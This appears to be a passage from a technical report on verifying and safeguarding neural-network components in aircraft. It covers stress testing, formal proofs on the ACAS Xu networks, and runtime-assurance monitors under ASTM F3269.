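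### Adversarial search

An adversarial search starts from an ordinary input and changes it gradually to make the output worse. At each step, the search program calculates the gradient, which describes how the output would respond to a small change in each input number. It then moves the input slightly in the direction that worsens the output most, while keeping the input within the allowed limits.

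*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems whose proposers ran such a search for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. The same effort would probably miss the spike. Outside the narrow band, the error and its gradient are both zero, so the search has no slope to follow. With 1,000 random starting points, the chance that at least one lands inside the band is only 18%. If one did, the search could climb to the full error of 100 knots.

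The competition also includes networks whose makers deliberately hid counterexamples (inputs that violate the property under test) from this kind of search.

### Adaptive stress testing

Many failures develop over time and involve more than one input. Two aircraft may come too close only after a particular series of turns, climbs and warnings. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely series of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), partly to test prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend.

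The method treats the system as a black box inside a simulator. At each step, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, which in these tests were the pilots' manoeuvres when they were not responding to a warning. The algorithm receives a reward according to three rules:

- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points equal to the miss distance, so a near miss scores better than a wide one.
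- At every earlier step, it receives the logarithm of the probability density of the disturbance it chose, so ordinary manoeuvres score better than bizarre ones.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to failure has the highest total if the bonus is large enough.

The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of the choices it has tried. At each branch it picks the choice with the highest value of

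*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the average reward after that choice, *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried the choice, and *c* sets how much it explores. Suppose *c* is 100 and the algorithm has visited a branch 100 times. One choice has an average reward of −300 after 60 tries, and another has −350 after 5 tries. Their scores are about −272 and −254, so the algorithm tries the second again despite its worse average. When it reaches a point it has not visited before, it finishes the run with random choices and uses the result to update the averages.

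The simulator did not expose the internal state of ACAS X, so the algorithm could not save a promising situation and return to it. Instead, it controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds from the start recreates the same situation and lets engineers reproduce any failure exactly.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found 25 in 100 encounters between three aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none.

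In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. In some cases with three aircraft, all three received conflicting coordination messages and were then told to climb at the same rate. The development team already knew about that problem and was working on it.

The encounters started in dangerous positions and the search steered them towards failure, so the 18% figure is not a collision rate. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision about once in every 5,700. The other 82 searches do not show that those encounters were safe, because the algorithm may have missed a failure.

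Adaptive stress testing needs only a simulator, so it would work in the same way on a neural network as it does on ACAS X, which is not one. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software*, Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues (2021) considered where the method could fit in a DO-178C project. They concluded that it is useful for finding errors in complex airborne software and appears compatible with the standard.

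### Coverage metrics for networks

Since a single image can execute all of a network's code, researchers have devised coverage metrics based on the network's units instead. The simplest, neuron coverage, is the fraction of units that at least one test switches on. Stricter metrics measure how fully the tests have exercised each unit's range of values, or whether they have produced particular combinations of values across units.

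For the component with the spike, the two tests described earlier achieve full neuron coverage but miss the fault. A metric that counted patterns would do better. Over the full range of readings, the three added units produce four patterns, two of which occur only inside the spike. A tester who noticed that those two were missing would know to look for readings that produce them.

But patterns soon become too numerous to cover. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Many are impossible, but finding out which ones is hard. A practical metric can include only some patterns, and there is no general reason to expect the faults to be among them.

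In the NASA presentation *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes NASA's own work on coverage for networks as early. For vision systems, Cofer suggests measuring coverage of scenarios, such as combinations of weather and position, instead of pixels or units. Both kinds of metric can reveal gaps in a set of tests, but a high score is weak evidence that faults are absent.

### A proof by hand

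A typical property has the form "for every input in set *X*, the output is in set *Y*". The simplest way to prove such a property is to replace each number in the calculation with an interval that contains all its possible values.

Consider a network of two units that passes a command *x* through unchanged but limits it to 1:

*y* = *r*(*x*) − *r*(*x* − 1)

As before, *r*(*z*) is the larger of *z* and 0. Engineers call a unit that follows this rule a ReLU. Suppose *x* can take any value from 0 to 2, and the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.2.

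| Quantity | Interval bounds | Actual range |
|---|---|---|
| Input *x* | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| First unit, *r*(*x*) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Second unit, *r*(*x* − 1) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Output *y* | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

The upper bound of 2 in the last row comes from subtracting the second unit's smallest value, 0, from the first unit's largest value, 2. No single input produces both values, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent even though they share the same *x*. The bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement.

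Bound-propagation tools often keep track of the shared input by using straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Here the first unit always equals *x*. The second unit bends at *x* = 1, but its output always lies between the line *x* − 1 below and the line *x*/2 above. This proves that *y* stays between 0 and 1, because *y* is at most *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1, and at least *x* − *x*/2, which is never negative.

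The result depends on choosing good lines. The second unit is also never below 0, but using that line would have given an upper bound of 2 again. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, adjusts its lines automatically to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, a method called branch and bound.

### Why exact answers can take so long

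Given enough time, an exact solver either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Once the solver fixes which ReLUs are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming can check the property efficiently. However, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a solver may have to check 2ⁿ linear problems for *n* units, one for each combination of on and off units.

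This is easy for the component with the spike, because its added units have only four possible patterns. A solver checking that the error never exceeds 1 knot would soon find a counterexample at 10.01. Random testing misses the spike because it is so narrow, but its width makes no difference to the solver.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work for every network. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a large family of hard problems quickly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove NP-completeness in *Reluplex* by turning a standard logic problem into a network.

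The puzzle has many true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not C" is 1 − *C*, and a ReLU can compute a whole clause:

1 − *r*(1 − (*A* + *B* + (1 − *C*)))

The result for each clause equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all *m* clauses, so its output reaches *m* only if the puzzle has a solution. Katz and colleagues add further units to handle inputs between 0 and 1. A fast solver for all networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and computer scientists generally doubt that such a solver exists.

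Checking a network does not always take as much work as the worst case. The solver Reluplex starts by letting a unit's input and output disagree, then repairs the disagreements one at a time. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if five repairs have failed to settle it. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds settled the rest. They also tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, none in more than 93 seconds, and no other solver solved more than three. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on this algorithm to verify convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

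### The ACAS Xu networks

The main test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which gives instructions to turn. Its developers first stored the instructions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified computers. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. A separate network handles each combination of one of five previous instructions and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network scores "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

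Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex:

| Situation | Required result | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proof for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proof for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proof for all |
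| Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proof for all |
| Nearby intruder approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proof |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proof |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previously "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |
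| Nearby intruder, previously "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Proof |
| Distant intruder, previously "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proof |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

Two properties failed, for different reasons. The 35 counterexamples to the property about the worst score were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous instruction even when the intruder is far away, and the property was at fault for not allowing this. The other counterexample was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

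Each of these proofs covers a single decision. A proof that the network chooses "strong right" does not show that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how both aircraft move and on later instructions. In their report on a 2026 verification competition, Sasaki and colleagues call properties of this kind open-loop and distinguish them from closed-loop properties, which cover the network and the system it controls over time.

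### Faster tools and larger networks

The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine benchmark. The 2025 competition used 186 combinations of network and property and allowed 116 seconds for each, so running all the checks takes less than six hours, although a tool may leave some unresolved. MathWorks has included these checks as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, since its first 2026 software release.

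The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a proof covers. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow small changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image.

For cameras, verification tools can often handle only tiny input regions. One benchmark tests whether networks with up to 7.4 million parameters still recognise an indoor object after the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas an aircraft on approach moves several metres between images.

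Realistic scenes are also hard to describe as sets of pixel values, because "a runway in light rain" does not correspond to a simple range for each pixel. Another benchmark avoids this problem by using a second network to generate camera images for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A tool can then check whole ranges of positions. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that they resemble what the real camera will record.

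### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most proofs treat a network as a formula in exact real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds at every step. Delseny and colleagues mention floating-point arithmetic as a concern but exclude implementation from their study.

A proven result can still hold after rounding if the proof leaves a margin. Suppose the requirement limits an error to 1 knot and the proof gives a bound of 0.9 knots. If engineers also show that rounding changes the output by no more than 0.01 knots, the error in the aircraft's version stays within 0.91 knots. With a proven bound of exactly 1 knot, the same rounding could break the requirement. The margin matters most when a network selects between options with nearly equal scores.

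The verification tools also round numbers. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues made it check its accumulated error regularly and restore its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. Some tools do account for rounding, including PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition.

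The competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, the second time accepting a counterexample if it came within one millionth of violating the property. With this tolerance, the number of incorrect or unsupported results in the main part of the competition rose from 62 to 495. Most came from SobolBox, a search tool that reports that properties hold without proving them. The other tools' total rose from 7 to 58, and α,β-CROWN had none in either count.

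An applicant who relies on such a tool would have to justify trusting it. One way is to have the tool produce a proof that a smaller, independent program can check. The organisers would like to require such proofs eventually.

### Proofs for components that vary

For a frozen network that runs deterministically, one proof covers every flight. Adaptation, random choices and retraining each change what engineers have to prove.

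If a component adapts, its parameters can be treated as extra inputs. Suppose adaptation can change the weight on the second unit of the command limiter from 1 to any value *w* between 0.9 and 1.1:

*y* = *r*(*x*) − *w* × *r*(*x* − 1)

When *x* is between 1 and 2, the output *y* equals 1 + (1 − *w*)(*x* − 1), which is never more than 1.1. When *x* is below 1, *y* equals *x*. The output therefore stays within the required limit of 1.2 whatever the component learns, as long as something keeps *w* within its limits. Testers no longer have to reproduce every possible learning history.

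This becomes difficult if many parameters can change. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and letting all its parameters vary would add about 13,000 more. The formula also multiplies unknown weights by unknown signals, so it is no longer linear even when the on/off state of every unit is fixed. The approach is most realistic for a component that adapts only a few parameters. Even then, proving that the aircraft remains stable requires an argument such as a Lyapunov proof, because a bound on each output is not enough.

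Engineers can sometimes handle an algorithm that makes random choices in the same way. If it uses one random number between 0 and 1, they can treat that number as an input and prove the property for all its values. If some values cause a failure, engineers can at most prove that the probability of failure is low enough.

Some tools rely on samples, so they offer only a probability, even for a deterministic network. The tool NNV, for example, can use conformal prediction for networks too large for its other methods. The basic idea is that if 999 measured errors and one new error all come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest. The method requires no knowledge of the network's interior, but a claim of one in a billion would need about a billion samples. As with the test-set bounds described earlier,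 the guarantee no longer holds if conditions in service differ from those in the samples.

Retraining produces a new function, so engineers have to repeat the proofs. For the ACAS Xu properties, this would have taken about ten days of computing in 2017 and would take at most six hours under the competition's present limits. Repeating the proofs is therefore practical for small networks, but the new attempts may fail. In the seed experiments described earlier, networks with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how often a verifier could prove anything about them.

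### Properties nobody wrote down

The main objection to using proof against unintended behaviour is that a proof covers only properties someone thought to write down, and unintended behaviour is often something nobody thought of. For example, Boeing's collision-avoidance network failed to turn away from some oncoming aircraft, and engineers discovered this because they had thought to check how it responded to oncoming aircraft.

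The ten ACAS Xu properties leave most of the network's behaviour unspecified. The property for an intruder straight ahead and approaching applies only at distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, within narrow ranges of angle and speed. By volume, this is about one part in 40 million of the region covered by the broadest property, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex ran out of time on the broadest property. Volume does not measure danger, however, and the small region contains some of the most urgent encounters.

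One response is to prove general properties, most commonly smoothness, that can be checked without imagining a particular fault. For example, a requirement could limit changes in the speed command to 10 knots per unit of sensor reading. A solver would then reject the component with the spike, whose output changes a thousand times as fast, even if nobody suspected a problem near a reading of 10.

A proven limit on slope also reduces the number of tests needed to cover the gaps between readings. If a solver showed that the component's error changes by at most 10 knots per unit of reading, rather than the 10,000 assumed earlier, about 500 tests would be enough instead of 500,000. Cofer lists a similar analysis, which bounds a network's output between its training points, among the methods available for trustworthy machine learning.

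A component can be smooth and still wrong, for example if it always commands 100 knots too much, so the tests still need correct answers to compare with. Proving smoothness everywhere also takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues did it by joining two copies of a network and comparing their outputs for nearby inputs, but this worked only for small networks. Even around single points, proof time rose steeply with the size of the region. At one point in an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds for the smallest region and about four hours for a region ten times as wide in each direction.

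Monotonicity, another general property, requires the output to move in only one direction as an input increases. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. More wear on the part should not produce a longer estimate. Collins also worked with EASA to show how proofs of stability, robustness and monotonicity could support the agency's learning assurance objectives.

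Brat describes a different approach, a NASA tool called Prophecy that takes candidate properties from the network itself. It looks for conditions under which the network seems always to give a certain output, then uses a solver to prove that it does. This can reveal rules that no engineer would have thought to write, but someone still has to read each one and recognise whether it is unwanted.

Engineers can address unintended behaviour most fully when the network replaces an existing algorithm, because they can try to prove that the two never differ by more than a stated amount. Such a proof would cover unforeseen behaviour without describing it. A search can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side in 2,700 encounters and looked for cases in which only one failed. Among the 27,000 best paths the search returned, 28 ended in a near mid-air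 collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, they found 39. Engineers could use the same method to look for cases that a retrained network handles worse than the old one.

A reference algorithm can be wrong, so a network that differs from it may be an improvement. The ACAS Xu table, for instance, lists answers only at separate points, and a network can sometimes do better because its output varies continuously between them. Even so, a disagreement gives engineers a specific case to examine.

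Cofer thinks developers may be able to show the absence of unintended functionality in networks that do a job conventional software can already do, but with less memory or computing time. For networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, Cofer proposes allowing uses up to level A if they are justified by formal proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Networks that interpret camera images are far larger and usually have no reference algorithm, and Cofer does not expect them to meet these objectives yet.

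## Bounding the component with a trusted monitor

An aircraft could use a camera network that cannot meet the objectives on unintended functionality, as long as something else stops the network's mistakes from causing harm. Runtime assurance is an architecture in which a trusted monitor replaces an untrusted component's output when that output becomes unsafe. The component remains opaque, so evaluators look for a transparent design and conventional code in the monitor and in whatever takes over from the component.

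The untrusted component can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, whose designers did not have to model the pilot, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

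### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper and to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". It works in four steps, which the computer repeats many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes a command.
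2. A simple controller, certified in the ordinary way, prepares its own command. It may be slow or uncomfortable, but engineers know from which states it can keep the aircraft safe.
3. The monitor predicts the state the aircraft will be in at the next check if it follows the complex controller's command.
4. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the switch passes on the complex controller's command. Otherwise, it passes on the simple controller's.

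*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in simplified notation is

*u* = *u*_complex if the predicted state is in *S*, and *u*_simple otherwise

where *u* is the command and *S* is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this set from the larger set of states that break no safety rule at the moment. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so it is in the larger set, but it is not in *S* because no brakes could stop it in time.

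### A taxiing aircraft near the runway edge

Suppose a learned component steers an aircraft along a runway. Let *d* be the distance in metres from the outer wheel to the runway edge, and *v* the sideways speed towards that edge. The simple controller can reduce *v* by *a* = 0.5 metres per second every second. Its correction takes *T* = 0.5 seconds to begin, and the aircraft drifts at a steady speed in the meantime. The aircraft can stay on the runway only if *d* is greater than

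*vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

| Sideways speed (m/s) | Drift before the correction begins (m) | Drift during the correction (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 9 | 10.5 |

An alarm at a fixed distance would be unsafe. If the monitor always triggered when the wheel was 2 metres from the edge, it would act in time at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, but at 2 m/s the aircraft would leave the runway still moving sideways at about 1.7 m/s.

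The monitor also has to allow for the time between checks. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the aircraft is 5.1 metres from the edge and drifting towards it at 2 m/s. The simple controller needs 5 metres to recover, so it still has enough room. But by the next check only 4.9 metres will be left, so the monitor has to switch now.

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If a wet surface halves the available correction, the distance needed at 2 m/s rises from 5 metres to 9. If the measured position can be wrong by a metre, the monitor has to add another metre to the distance. Designers also need a stricter condition for giving control back, or the system could switch back and forth several times a second near the threshold, which engineers call chattering.

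### Prediction on a real vehicle

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much margin a real vehicle needs. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path. They calculated in advance the states from which each of two simple controllers could recover, then repeatedly reversed the untrusted controller's steering commands.

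In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the calculation, predicting a single control step ahead (0.05 seconds) was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot it was far from enough. Added up over three circular tracks and three arrangements of the simple controllers, the results were:

| Prediction (seconds ahead) | Times a simple controller took over | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation (m) |
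|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.7 |

The simplified equations left out effects such as wheel slip, so the proof held for the equations but not for the robot. Predicting further ahead compensated for this by making the monitor switch earlier. The evidence for the longest prediction setting is limited, since 70 takeovers without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of about 4% per takeover.

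The team then trained a neural network to imitate a human operator and let it drive. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, it completed three runs on an urban track and stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. On average, a simple controller had to take over once per run, for about a second at most.

### The ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM International has standardised this architecture as F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. ASTM lists the second edition (2021) as active. The committee wrote it for unmanned aircraft but expects that parts of it may suit crewed ones.

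The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function and each fallback a recovery function. An input manager between the sensors and the trusted parts rejects impossible values and checks whether independent measurements agree. Designers set two limits. The system has failed if it crosses the outer limit, such as the runway edge. The monitor switches to a recovery function at the inner limit, like the distances in the runway example. After a switch, the complex function may regain control or the recovery function may keep it for the rest of the flight.

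Designers also have to work out the system's coverage, the conditions in which the protection works:

*D* = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …)

Each *R* is the set of conditions that one recovery function can handle, and each *M* is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. The symbol ∪ means all the conditions in any of the sets, and ∩ means only the conditions that the sets share. If the only monitor needs GPS and the only recovery function needs a dry runway, the coverage is limited to dry runways with good GPS reception. The standard forbids using the system outside those conditions.

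The trusted parts need as much rigour as the function they protect. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, explain that if the complex function would have needed level A, the monitor, switch and recovery function need level A too. The architecture still saves work because level A then applies to a small conventional program instead of a neural network. ASTM also tells designers not to use the architecture to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

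ASTM says the architecture can reduce hazards from "nondeterministic or unexpected behavior" and allow manufacturers to improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. In the 2021 edition, ASTM acknowledged that no accepted formal guidance yet existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions, so an applicant who follows the standard must still persuade the authority.

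### The Collins Aerospace demonstration

Collins Aerospace built a system of this kind around the taxiway network described earlier, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The company worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute in a programme funded by DARPA, the US military research agency, and used a taxiing system from Boeing. The team based the architecture on the first edition of F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017).

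Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional means, as Cofer explains:

- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's movements from GPS velocity. It was the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor found the painted line with ordinary edge detection. It took over if GPS was missing or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS monitor's accumulated error.
- The inertial monitor added up acceleration measurements, starting from the last good estimate. It served when the other two were unavailable.

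A selector chose the estimate with the smallest uncertainty, and another program used it to command normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. The fallback was therefore to slow down or stop instead of steering by another method. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which reduced unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

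The team tested the morning-trained network in the afternoon, as described earlier, and also took a network trained only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. Cofer presents individual runs without counting failures or unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. Taxiing is a favourable case because a rough position estimate is enough to keep an aircraft on the runway, even if only the network can hold it accurately on the centreline.

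### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The Collins system had a fourth monitor, which checked whether the camera image resembled the training data. Koutsoukos describes one way to build such a monitor in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* and lists airport images among the data used to evaluate it. One version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on morning images usually reconstructs other morning images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can measure how unfamiliar an image is.

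The monitor then needs a threshold for the score. In conformal anomaly detection, engineers set it using the scores of familiar images kept out of training and the ranking argument described earlier for conformal prediction. If the alarm sounds whenever a new image is among the ten strangest of 1,000, the false-alarm rate on familiar images is 1%.

That rate is too high for a system that stops the aircraft at every alarm. At ten images a second, it would produce 360 false alarms an hour. Designers could wait for ten alarms in a row, but this would add about a second to the delay in the runway example and, at 2 m/s, raise the distance needed from 5 metres to 7. Successive images are also similar, so a single odd shadow may set off all ten alarms and stop the aircraft anyway.

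The method does not guarantee any limit on missed alarms. Testers can measure how often a monitor fails to flag afternoon images, but that rate does not show how often it would miss snow or a dirty lens. Cofer's account of the taxiing demonstration gives neither a missed-alarm rate nor a false-alarm rate.

A network can also be wrong on a familiar input. The speed-command component described earlier goes wrong at a reading of 10.01, only 0.01 from a reading in its training data, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would probably miss the error. A simple output check, such as a limit on how fast the speed command may change, would easily catch it. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* proposes a more systematic output check, in which a program derives the requirements that the rest of the system places on a perception network, and engineers then monitor whether the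 network meets them in operation.

Collins used its image monitor only to help decide when the aircraft could resume normal operation after slowing or stopping. A missed alarm is less dangerous in this role because the conventional monitors can intervene again.

### How the claim changes

An applicant who uses this architecture no longer has to argue that the network does nothing unintended. Cofer concedes that the component "may still contain surprises" but claims they cannot affect the system's safety. The argument holds for any command the component might produce, so it covers components that make random choices or adapt in flight as well as frozen ones. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers do not have to reverify the protection each time they change the component.

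This is true of the switching logic, but the risk still depends on how often the component needs correcting. If the component goes wrong once in 1,000 hours and the protection fails on one takeover in 10,000, the system fails about once in 10 million hours, which is the limit for a hazardous condition. If a retrained component went wrong once an hour, the system would fail about once in 10,000 hours with the same protection. Hobbs and colleagues accept that the architecture still requires some confidence in the component.

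The architecture is attractive because testers could support the two figures separately, with about 3,000 error-free hours and 30,000 successful takeovers. Showing the combined rate directly would take about 30 million hours. However, the tested takeovers have to resemble those in service. If fog causes errors in both the network and the monitor, and the testers tried takeovers only in clear weather, the real failure rate could be much higher than the calculated one.

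Rushby suggests treating a monitor generated from a formally analysed safety argument as "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults. Suppose engineers judge that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contains any fault. Even if a faulty monitor failed every time the component did, the expected failure rate would still be one in 10 million hours, provided that doubts about the monitor are unrelated to doubts about the component. The engineers no longer have to assume that the two fail independently, but they do have to defend the figure of 1 in 10,000, which they judged rather than measured. That figure also doesn't cover bad input data, which even a perfect monitor can receive.

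A monitor protects only against the hazards it checks for. One that keeps the aircraft on the runway does not stop it from hitting a parked truck. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, recommends choosing the properties to monitor from the safety analysis of the whole aircraft, because certified software nearly always meets its own detailed requirements even when the aircraft is in danger.

Monitors are also limited to enforcing properties of the form "this bad thing never happens". In the Airbus fuel incident described earlier, the fault was that something good, the transfer of fuel, never happened. Rushby's solution is to add a deadline. A monitor can check a rule such as "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour" because the system breaks it at a definite moment.

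### When no simple fallback exists

In the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute's *AFE 87* (2020), engineers from the aerospace industry, the FAA and NASA warn that an independent monitor is effective only if ordinary avionics could perform the component's function. But much of the interest in machine learning comes from functions that ordinary avionics cannot perform. For these, the engineers suggest a monitor that compares the component's internal data with a reference model or earlier recordings. This may detect a problem, but the aircraft still needs a safe way to respond.

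No simple program can check whether a network has identified an object correctly, but designers can sometimes monitor the result of the network's work instead. For example, if the network helps an aircraft avoid collisions, a monitor can check whether the aircraft keeps a safe distance from everything around it. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute regards this technique as well understood, but it still requires another way to detect objects that the network misses.

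The fallback also has to suit the operation. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo drone that ends its flight if it is about to reach a populated area. Ending the flight is reasonable over empty land with nobody on board, but not for an airliner. Another of their examples, a learning autopilot for small aircraft, has the pilot as a second fallback. A pilot may need several seconds to react, and a 5-second delay in the runway example raises the distance needed at only 1 m/s from 1.5 metres to 6.

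### When the monitor shares the error

Suppose the taxiing aircraft is 3 metres from the edge and drifting towards it at 2 m/s, but the network estimates the distance as 6 metres. A monitor that uses the network's estimate will calculate that 5 metres are enough and do nothing, even if its program is correct. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute therefore calls for suitable separation between the monitor and the component, including their sensors, power and computers.

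The Collins design achieves much of this independence by using GPS and inertial measurements. Its computer-vision monitor is less independent, because glare that obscures a camera's image can cause both a neural network and an edge detector to fail.

Separate sensors can fail too. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, moved wildly because its autopilot was responding to almost random data. Two accelerometers in the unit that supplied the data were faulty, and the unit's software was designed on the assumption that at most one would be. Rushby points out that a monitor could not simply have checked that assumption, because it is not always possible to tell which parts are faulty. A system-level response could still have helped, such as switching the autopilot to another source of air data.

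### When switching is the hazard

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a severe upset when their main displays went blank. The display system had correctly measured a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, but it treated the reading as implausible and reset itself. Rushby uses the case to show that a response to a suspected fault can be more dangerous than the fault.

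A false alarm in the Collins system could stop an aircraft on a runway where another is about to land. Designers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real problems or act later. Jäger and colleagues faced this tradeoff with a monitor that estimated how sharply the path was bending. Noise caused false alarms when the monitor used only a few nearby points, but using many could hide a sharp bend.

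Switching between fallbacks can also be risky. With a prediction of half a second, all three of the robot's violations occurred when the system could choose between the two simple controllers, and Jäger and colleagues traced them to a direct switch to the faster one during recovery. An aircraft with several monitors could also receive conflicting demands, such as to climb to avoid terrain and descend to avoid traffic. The ASTM standard requires a priority scheme for such conflicts and a smooth handover. It also recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent chattering. It gives no number for that rate because an unnecessary stop may be harmless on one aircraft and dangerous on another.

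### Damage and certification at run time

A fallback designed for an intact aircraft may not work on a damaged one. If steering damage reduced the available correction in the runway example from 0.5 to 0.1, the distance needed at 1 m/s would rise from 1.5 metres to 5.5, and a monitor still using the old figure would intervene too late.

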